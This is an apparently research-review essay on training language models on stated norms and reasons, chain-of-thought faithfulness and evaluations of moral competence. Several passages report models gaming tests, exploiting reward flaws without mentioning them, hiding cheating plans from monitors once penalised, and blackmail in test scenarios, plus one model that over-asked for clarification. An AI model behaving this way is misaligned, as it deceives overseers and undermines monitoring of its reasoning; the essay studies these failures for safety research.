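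All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheaper one. When the charter and the price later conflicted, models trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and models trained on profit documents chose the cheaper crew 92% of the time. This agrees with the cheese experiment. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases in which the clerk chose the cheaper crew against the charter, the charter models followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it had taken 190 million tokens of midtraining to produce their preference. The opposite change reduced how often the profit models chose the cheaper crew from 92% to 46%.

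After training on the 164 examples, the model still knew the charter and claimed to prefer rules over profit about as often as before, so a developer who only talked to it would not have noticed the difference.

This result is close to what log loss should produce, although it looks brittle. Imagine a learner that considers two accounts of the clerk. In one, the clerk follows the charter 99% of the time, and in the other, the clerk picks the cheapest crew 99% of the time. The other 8,028 examples fit both accounts equally well, so they don't change the odds. Each of the 164 is at least 99 times as probable on the second account, so three of them are enough to shift the odds by a factor of almost a million. The 164 make up only 2% of the examples, but no others distinguish the charter from the price, and all of them favor price. The learner has correctly inferred what this clerk does. The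 documents gave it no reason to treat the charter as a standard that the clerk was violating.

Developers most need documents for situations they cannot demonstrate, but the results for those situations were uneven. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that covered five clauses of the charter and left out two that appeared in the documents. Charter documents raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gains shrank when the researchers also replaced the documents' worked examples of the two clauses with descriptions. In a separate test with an invented programming language, compliance with rules missing from the fine-tuning examples fell as fine-tuning continued.

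Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In one model that did not generate rationales, charter documents raised charter-following by 34% after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8% after reinforcement learning on the ambiguous cases. Versions that generated rationales often discussed the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheaper crew.

Other groups have had similar trouble. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, report that the advantage of training on documents disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction-tuning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training one model on 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which AIs behave well, and another on scenarios in which they behave badly. After reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, the two models did about equally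 well on most conversation tests. On tool-use tests, neither differed from a model trained without such documents.

Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effect of the constitution documents survived reinforcement learning. The results may differ because the later training rewarded different things. Their reinforcement learning used harmlessness tasks, which rewarded the kind of behavior the documents encouraged, while OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. OpenAI's documents also depicted AIs behaving well or badly rather than setting out a specification. No experiment has varied these factors separately, so the disagreement is hard to interpret, but it would be unwise to expect the documents' effect to survive later training that rewards something else.

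### Other explanations for the gains

The evidence that models learn better from reasons is weaker than the headline figures make it look. In *Teaching Claude Why*, a second instance of Claude rewrote all the advice to fit the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, harmful actions rose from about 1% to 19%. The unrewritten answers were advice about the same dilemmas and presumably gave reasons too, so the presence of reasons cannot fully explain the 1% rate. Rewriting might have improved the reasons, or made the answers more careful, more accurate or clearer about which norms to follow. Similarly, the instructions that reduced the rate from 15% to 3% specified what the model should value as well as prompting it to reason.

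Alternatively, the training may have changed how the model predicts AI characters will behave. A base model is trained on many science fiction stories in which an AI that faces replacement turns on its makers, and it may continue a test scenario as if it were one of them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found that adding documents about well-behaved AI to a small model's pre-training text cut its score for misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. One would expect this if the model had learned good conduct as a trait of a particular character, since the reasons against blackmail don't depend on the AI's name.

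This explanation probably accounts for much of the effect of the documents and stories. It fits the advice results less well because the user faces the dilemma in that data, although a model could still infer from thoughtful advice what sort of character gives it. Repeating the name test after the advice training would help show whether the explanation also covers those results. If the harmful actions stayed rare under every name, the model would have learned something about blackmail and not only about Claude.

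In OpenAI's results, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better on a test of concern for human well-being than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs, and both did better than the model trained without extra documents. OpenAI's tentative explanation is that either set of documents makes the subject of alignment more salient. If so, some of the benefit comes from raising the topic, regardless of how the AIs in the documents behave.

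Li and colleagues did test whether added detail could account for the benefit of explanations, and subrules did reduce harmful actions. The evidence that explanations work better than subrules comes mainly from how often two models misused their policies, as judged from the models' generated reasoning.

A more direct experiment would keep the actions and response length fixed and vary only the reasons. One set of responses would give the real reasons for each action, and another would give reasons taken from unrelated cases. If models trained on the two sets performed equally well, the content of the reasons would not matter. Researchers could also use a version of the defeat test. They would train a model on a rule and its purpose, such as keeping a patient's location private to protect him from a violent relative, and then ask about a case where the relative has died. A model that had learned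 the purpose, and not only the rule, should then be more willing to share the location.

The tests are a limitation. Li et al. and Kutasov et al. rely heavily on a few related scenarios in which an AI faces a temptation, and several of their scores are too close to zero to show further improvement. Both groups were also testing methods they or their sponsors had developed. A team at Google DeepMind provides some outside support. It fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on conversations that displayed desirable traits, and the model improved on all four tests that differed from the training. Adding documents helped on most of these tests, but only after many weeks without success, and the early models could list the traits but did not yet reliably act on them.

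The same team describes how individually good examples can together teach a bad norm. They wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they wrote sensible examples of this. The trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Every example had shown a case where asking was right, so the data didn't teach the model when not to ask.

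### Whether the loss has to change

Changing the data can have much the same effect as changing the objective. Suppose a reward-based method would produce a model with the probabilities q*(x) from the formula above. A developer could collect a very large number of answers from this model and train a second network on them with log loss. The second network would have the lowest loss when it reproduced q*(x), so it would end up with the same norm without receiving a reward. Filtering works similarly. If a model generates responses and a judge discards the bad ones, the first step of log-loss training on the rest changes the model in the same direction, on average, as a reward of 1 for each response the judge kept and 0 for the others.

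A model can therefore learn a norm from its training data even if the loss function doesn't include that norm. The cheese experiment shows this on a small scale, with a base model and two values that its developers chose freely. But in each of these experiments, somebody applied a standard before training began. Workers judged violations, researchers wrote specifications, and Claude revised its advice using the constitution. Where they judged badly, training with log loss would teach the model their mistakes, and so would training with a reward based on the same judgments.

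The choice of loss matters more when the training data conflict. Log loss treats a sentence from a specification and a record of someone ignoring that specification as text to predict, and gives neither authority over the other. A developer who wants the charter to prevail over 164 bad examples has to find and remove them, or check each example against the charter, either with a filter before training or with a reward during training. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their data to stop a model from learning to cheat if later tasks reward cheating, and they say developers still need a way to keep those rewards consistent with the constitution.

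## Whether stated reasons produce the output

A model can learn to produce explanations as it learns to produce any other text. After "the bridge is unsafe because", log loss rewards the reasons people usually give for calling a bridge unsafe, even if something else produced the model's verdict. Later training can make good explanations more likely without changing what the verdict depends on. Every objective that rewards stated reasons has this problem, including process supervision, rubrics and training on the examples in *Teaching Claude Why* that discuss an assistant's values. Someone still has to apply the basis test, which checks whether the stated reasons produced the output. Researchers call a rationale faithful if it passes.

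### Cues that the rationale leaves out

The simplest check is to add a cue that should not affect the answer, see whether the answer changes, and look for the cue in the rationale. Turpin and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They put solved examples before each multiple-choice question and, in one version, ordered the options so that the right answer to every example was (A). The models then chose (A) more often. Across thirteen reasoning tasks, such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

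The explanations defended the wrong answers on grounds other than the cue. Asked whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible, a model normally wrote that players do shoot from outside the 18-yard box. When the cue favoured "implausible", it wrote that the phrase probably belonged to another sport. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that followed a cue, and only one mentioned the cue.

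Those models reasoned step by step only because the prompt told them to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two models trained with reinforcement learning to generate long rationales. They gave the models exam questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude's rationale mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. The rationales that left out the hint were longer on average, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

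Rewarding right answers made the rationales more faithful at first, but the share of faithful rationales levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Chen and colleagues also trained models in six environments where a flaw let them earn the reward for a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

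These hints took no work to use, so a model could follow one without generating anything about it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports tests with hints that yielded an answer only after some calculation. The rationales nearly always showed that calculation. A rationale therefore seems more trustworthy as a record of difficult work than as a list of everything that influenced the answer.

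A more recent experiment compares the rationale a model generates before a verdict with the justification it gives afterwards. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models 200 ambiguous moral dilemmas. A judge model classified each argument by kind, such as an argument from consequences or from an established rule. For every model whose rationales they could score, the rationale and the justification used different kinds of argument on at least 20% of the dilemmas.

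That figure does not measure how often the models were unfaithful, because a verdict can rest on two reasons, and the single judge model that did all the classifying may have labelled two versions of one argument differently. GPT-5.4's reasoning could not be scored because OpenAI returns it encrypted, and the developers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro release only summaries of their models' reasoning. Even perfect agreement between the two texts would not show that either had produced the verdict.

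### Cutting the rationale and looking inside the model

Researchers can also edit the rationale and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut rationales short, inserted mistakes into them or replaced them with filler, and then had the model answer. If the answer stays the same without the second half of the rationale, the model did not need that half. Answers depended on the rationale much more on some tasks than on others, and on most tasks larger models depended on it less than smaller ones did.

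Both outcomes of such an edit are ambiguous. Suppose a rationale about the bridge reports a sag of three centimetres and a researcher changes this to "no sag". If the model still answers "unsafe", it may not have used the rationale, or it may have corrected the error by checking the original text, as a careful reader would. If the answer changes, the rationale affected it. But some other factor may have already biased the model towards "unsafe" when it generated the rationale, in which case the rationale only passed on that bias.

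Researchers have to trace causes inside the network to find that earlier influence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of internal features approximated the total while another determined that its last digit was 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. That method shows that 95 is correct, so the model gave a good evidential reason for its answer, but not the operative one.

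Tracing suits arithmetic because researchers know what to look for. But Henselmans and colleagues note that researchers cannot yet use it to confirm that a moral verdict is based on the morally relevant considerations.

### Training on the right reasons

A developer can put the operative reason into the objective itself. Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed this for classifiers in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). A person marks the parts of the input that should not matter, and training penalises the model for being sensitive to them. For one training example, leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, the loss is

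−Σₖ yₖ log qₖ + λ Σ_d [A_d × ∂(Σₖ log qₖ)/∂x_d]²

The first term is the usual log loss, where qₖ is the probability the model gives to class k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In the second term, x_d is one feature of the input, and A_d is 1 if the person marked that feature as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much a small change in the feature would change the model's log probabilities. The developer chooses λ, which sets the strength of the penalty.

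To see what the second term adds, suppose that in every training text a sagging beam and engineering vocabulary occur together or not at all. Code each as +1 when present and −1 when absent, and let the model's probability that the bridge is unsafe be

1 / (1 + e^−(a × sag + b × vocabulary))

The model can give weight to the sag (a), the vocabulary (b) or both. The last column of the table covers the case where someone has marked the vocabulary as irrelevant and λ is 1.

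| Weight on sag | Weight on vocabulary | Log loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.018 | 14.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.018 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.018 | 0 |

Log loss is the same for all three models, although the first would fail the separation test completely. The penalty favours the model that relies on the sag, and it does not require new texts in which one feature appears without the other.

Ross and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits. In the training images, the shade of a small grey patch in one corner revealed the digit, but in the test images the shade was random. An ordinary network relied on the patch and did badly on the test. When the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant, the network recovered most of the lost accuracy. For cases where nobody knows what to mark, they trained a series of networks, penalising each for using the features that earlier networks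 had relied on. A person could then choose the network that used the most sensible features.

The method is hard to transfer to language. A patch sits in a known corner of an image, but engineering vocabulary can appear anywhere in a text. A derivative also describes the effect of tiny changes to the input, and deleting a sentence is a large change. Later work on language models has therefore trained them on pairs of texts. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 to give the same response to a question with a misleading cue as it had given without the cue. On new tasks, this reduced biased reasoning by 86% for that kind of cue and by an average of 37% for other kinds.

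In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to admit when a cue had influenced it, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded following cues to wrong answers. Afterwards, 6% of its responses exploited a cue without admitting it, compared with 88% for a model given only the reinforcement learning and 99% for one first trained to ignore cues.

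The model that learned to admit the influence still followed the cues, so it did well on the basis test and badly on the separation test. Admitting the influence doesn't make its answers any better, but it does let users discount them. The model that had learned to ignore cues began closer to what a developer wants, but it stopped ignoring them as soon as training rewarded something else.

### When graders read the rationale

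A grader that penalises bad reasons in rationales can train a model to hide them. Suppose a model working as a mechanic earns 1 point for a sale and nothing otherwise, and it inspects a car whose brake pads are sound. If it reports that they are sound, it earns 0. If it recommends new pads, it earns 1, whether its rationale mentions the sales target or cites wear that isn't there. Now suppose a grader deducts half a point whenever a rationale mentions the target. The candid sale earns 0.5, while the deceptive sale still earns 1 and the honest report still earns 0. Training now favours the deceptive sale, whose rationale doesn't mention the sales target.

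In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) describe a model that, while being trained on programming tasks, found ways to pass the tests without solving the problems. It often stated its plan to do so in its rationales. When the researchers penalised rationales that contained such plans, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing this in its rationales.

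The same thing can happen when the grader rewards good qualities. If rationales that mention the patient's interests score well, the model will mention them, and the mention will be weaker evidence of what led to its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, warns that the opportunity to oversee models by reading their rationales may be fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect that opportunity. An ungraded rationale is useful because training puts less pressure on the model to leave things out of the rationale than out of the answer.

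OpenAI adopted a similar rule for reinforcement learning in its guidelines of 29 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model does not learn to evade monitoring. The rule removes direct pressure on the reasoning, but indirect pressure may remain, because the same network generates the reasoning and the answer, and habits that graders reward in answers could spread to the reasoning.

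OpenAI had already broken such a rule by accident, when graders read the rationales in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI's report on the mistake, presents evidence that this did not make the rationales harder to monitor. Redwood Research reviewed that evidence and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. So a limited amount of grading need not make rationales harder to monitor, although the pressure in Baker's experiment directly targeted what the monitor was looking for.

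OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not appear to degrade monitorability much, and that models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor. Monitorability here is how well a monitor can predict aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will deceive. It is a weaker property than faithfulness, since a rationale full of excuses may reveal that a model is cheating without stating its real reasons. The study predates GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. In OpenAI's *Research and releases*, the summary of Astra's safety overview still lists monitoring the model's reasoning among the remaining challenges.

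The rule conflicts with process supervision, in which a grader has to read the steps. A developer could avoid the conflict by having the model produce two texts: a private rationale that no grader sees and a worked solution that a checker marks. Little is lost in mathematics, because a proof is valid however the model found it. More is lost in ethics, because the grader can reward a good public justification, but the only hint of whether the model decided on those grounds is in the private rationale.

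### Acceptable answers and the reasons behind them

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors (2026) focused on this question in a *Nature* paper on evaluating the morals of language models. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them based on morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated what speakers know of their language from how they use it.

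Two assistants might both advise a doctor to tell a patient her diagnosis, one because she asked to know and the other because text about doctors and honesty usually ends with the doctor telling the patient. Their advice would differ only in unusual cases, such as when a patient has asked not to be told. Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling the two apart the facsimile problem. A language model's design does not guarantee that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning in the answer. Haas and colleagues therefore recommend adversarial tests, which try to show that a model is not competent, alongside tests that could confirm that it is.

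Even if a reliable facsimile would be good enough because only the outputs affect anyone, people would still need evidence that it was reliable. A news article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May works, quotes the paper as saying that competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". A hospital that wants a model to help allocate organs for transplant can't test every case in advance, but knowing which considerations the model responds to gives the hospital some basis for predicting what it will do in the cases it hasn't been tested on. This argument does not require the model to care about patients. *Anthropomorphism* observes that a stronger notion of competence, one that requires concern and responsibility, would exclude current models from the start.

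Most evaluations have not tested competence even in the weaker sense. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers and found that they focused mainly on whether models match human judgments. A model can match those judgments by predicting what people would say, including their errors.

### Finding what matters in a story

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested something closer to reasoning. Six models and a group of lay people read twelve short moral stories, picked out the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained them, reached a judgment and named any further information they would want. Another 590 people then compared pairs of responses without being professional ethicists themselves. From their choices, the researchers estimated a score β for each model relative to the human responses, such that

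P(raters prefer the model's response) = 1 / (1 + e^−β)

On stories from published datasets, no model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks. GPT-4o had a β of 0.33 for picking out relevant features, so raters would prefer its response to the human one 58% of the time.

The researchers suspected that the stories had greatly helped the models find the relevant features. Published dilemmas leave out irrelevant detail and use words such as "steal" and "lie", which signal what is at stake. So they prepared twelve new stories with the loaded words removed and irrelevant details mixed in. This is a separation test, because the moral reasons appear without the wording that usually accompanies them. On the new stories, three of the six models did significantly worse than people at finding the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score, a β of −0.35, which means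 a 41% chance of being preferred. Models and people did about equally well at explaining why the features mattered and at reaching a conclusion.

Two details make the result less damning. The models were compared with the best of several human responses to each story. Professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment, and raters did not prefer their responses to those of lay people on any task. Philosophers may be no better at everyday dilemmas, or the raters may have been rewarding style. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and three of them handled the harder stories well enough.

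### Lofty reasons and long lists

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) draw a harsher conclusion in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, suggesting that post-training has taught models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development behind it, which they call moral ventriloquism. They sorted more than 600 responses by 13 models to six classic dilemmas into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through obeying rules, to universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' responses, compared with about 20% of typical human responses. Small models reasoned at nearly the same stage as large ones, and the stage hardly changed from one dilemma to another.

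The finding is consistent with the worry that a model can give good reasons merely because they are likely text, but does not confirm it. A model should not reason like the average adult if the average adult reasons less well, and one that always gave good reasons would also always score high. Responses at the same stage can appeal to quite different considerations, so a constant stage does not show that a model ignores the dilemma.

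Their most relevant analysis compares stated reasons with choices. Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, argued from high principles but chose actions that the researchers associated with lower stages. This is uncertain evidence, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasoning, not choices, and people at any stage can argue for either option. Across all the models, reasons and choices were fairly strongly associated, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. An older comparison, in MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, found a much larger mismatch. The general values that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in their judgments of particular cases, compared with 17% to 38% for people.

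The more optimistic case starts from a benchmark, *MoReBench* (2025), for which 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and a judge model decides whether a response meets it. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that models wrote open-ended analyses while the experts wrote lists of criteria. (Lazar also co-wrote the critical study by Kilov and colleagues.) When Zhu and Lazar had models write lists too, three leading models' lists covered 84% to 89% of the considerations in the experts' lists.

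| Model | Share of expert considerations in its list | Score for its open-ended response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

By the benchmark's own standard, 44% of the experts' criteria were not general enough, and rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. In 100 cases chosen to favour the experts, considerations found only in the models' lists outnumbered those found only in the experts' lists by 2.26 to 1.

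This is good evidence that low scores on the benchmark did not reflect ignorance of moral considerations, though the small models' results make it less impressive. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, captured more of the experts' considerations than Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet scored 18 points lower when it had to write an analysis. Either listing considerations is easy or the judge model scores long lists too highly. Zhu and Lazar distinguish the knowledge shown in a list from the ability to organise considerations into an argument. A list also contains no verdict, so even a score of 100% would not show which considerations a verdict would be based on, and the facsimile problem would remain.

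The critical and optimistic studies are mostly compatible. Models can list nearly everything an expert would when asked, but some overlook what matters when it isn't flagged in a story. The studies differ mainly on how much these oversights should count against the models' success at listing.

### Which tests models have passed

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested models' choices without relying on their explanations. The researchers put nine leading models in charge of three simulated systems, such as one that monitors an industrial site. In that scenario, a chemical leak is developing, the model's instructions are to wait for a legal review, and the circumstances suggest that waiting will cause harm. They worded the scenario in five ways without changing the facts, and also varied the harm from a contained leak to the poisoning of a nearby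 school. Rewording alone changed how often a model acted by up to 99 percentage points, from almost never to almost always.

That is the worst case, not the average, and the scenarios deliberately leave two defensible options, so a small change could alter the choice of a model that is close to its threshold. Still, a scenario's wording is no reason to let a leak spread, so the models fail the separation test here. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study with a similar result, in which irrelevant emotional context shifted moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. The o1 preview has the best results on this test, in tasks with exact rules, but even there it was less accurate when the answer was improbable.

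The defeat test has received less attention. Libert and colleagues included a version of it, in which a manager gives permission to intervene and so removes the reason for waiting. When they combined this with their other conditions, no model behaved coherently across all three scenarios, and success in one scenario did not predict success in another. Henselmans and colleagues questioned models about their own arguments, such as whether a predicted consequence was really likely. The models defended themselves well above the minimum standard. But a skilled advocate can do the same for a position she holds for reasons other than the ones she gives, and the researchers found it hard to tell whether a model that retracted a claim was responding to a good objection or merely giving way.

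The clearest passes on the basis test come from small networks whose workings researchers have traced, such as the ones that learned Othello and modular addition. Larger models come close to passing when a problem is so hard that they need the rationale to solve it, as with METR's complicated hints. They failed with simple hints in 2025, and no experiment has shown a model passing the test for moral verdicts.

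Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could run the model again on two edited versions of the story, one without the consideration the model cited for its verdict and one without a detail of similar length that it did not cite. If the model advises the doctor to tell the patient because she asked to know, its support for telling her should weaken when her request is removed and stay the same when the colour of the waiting room is removed.
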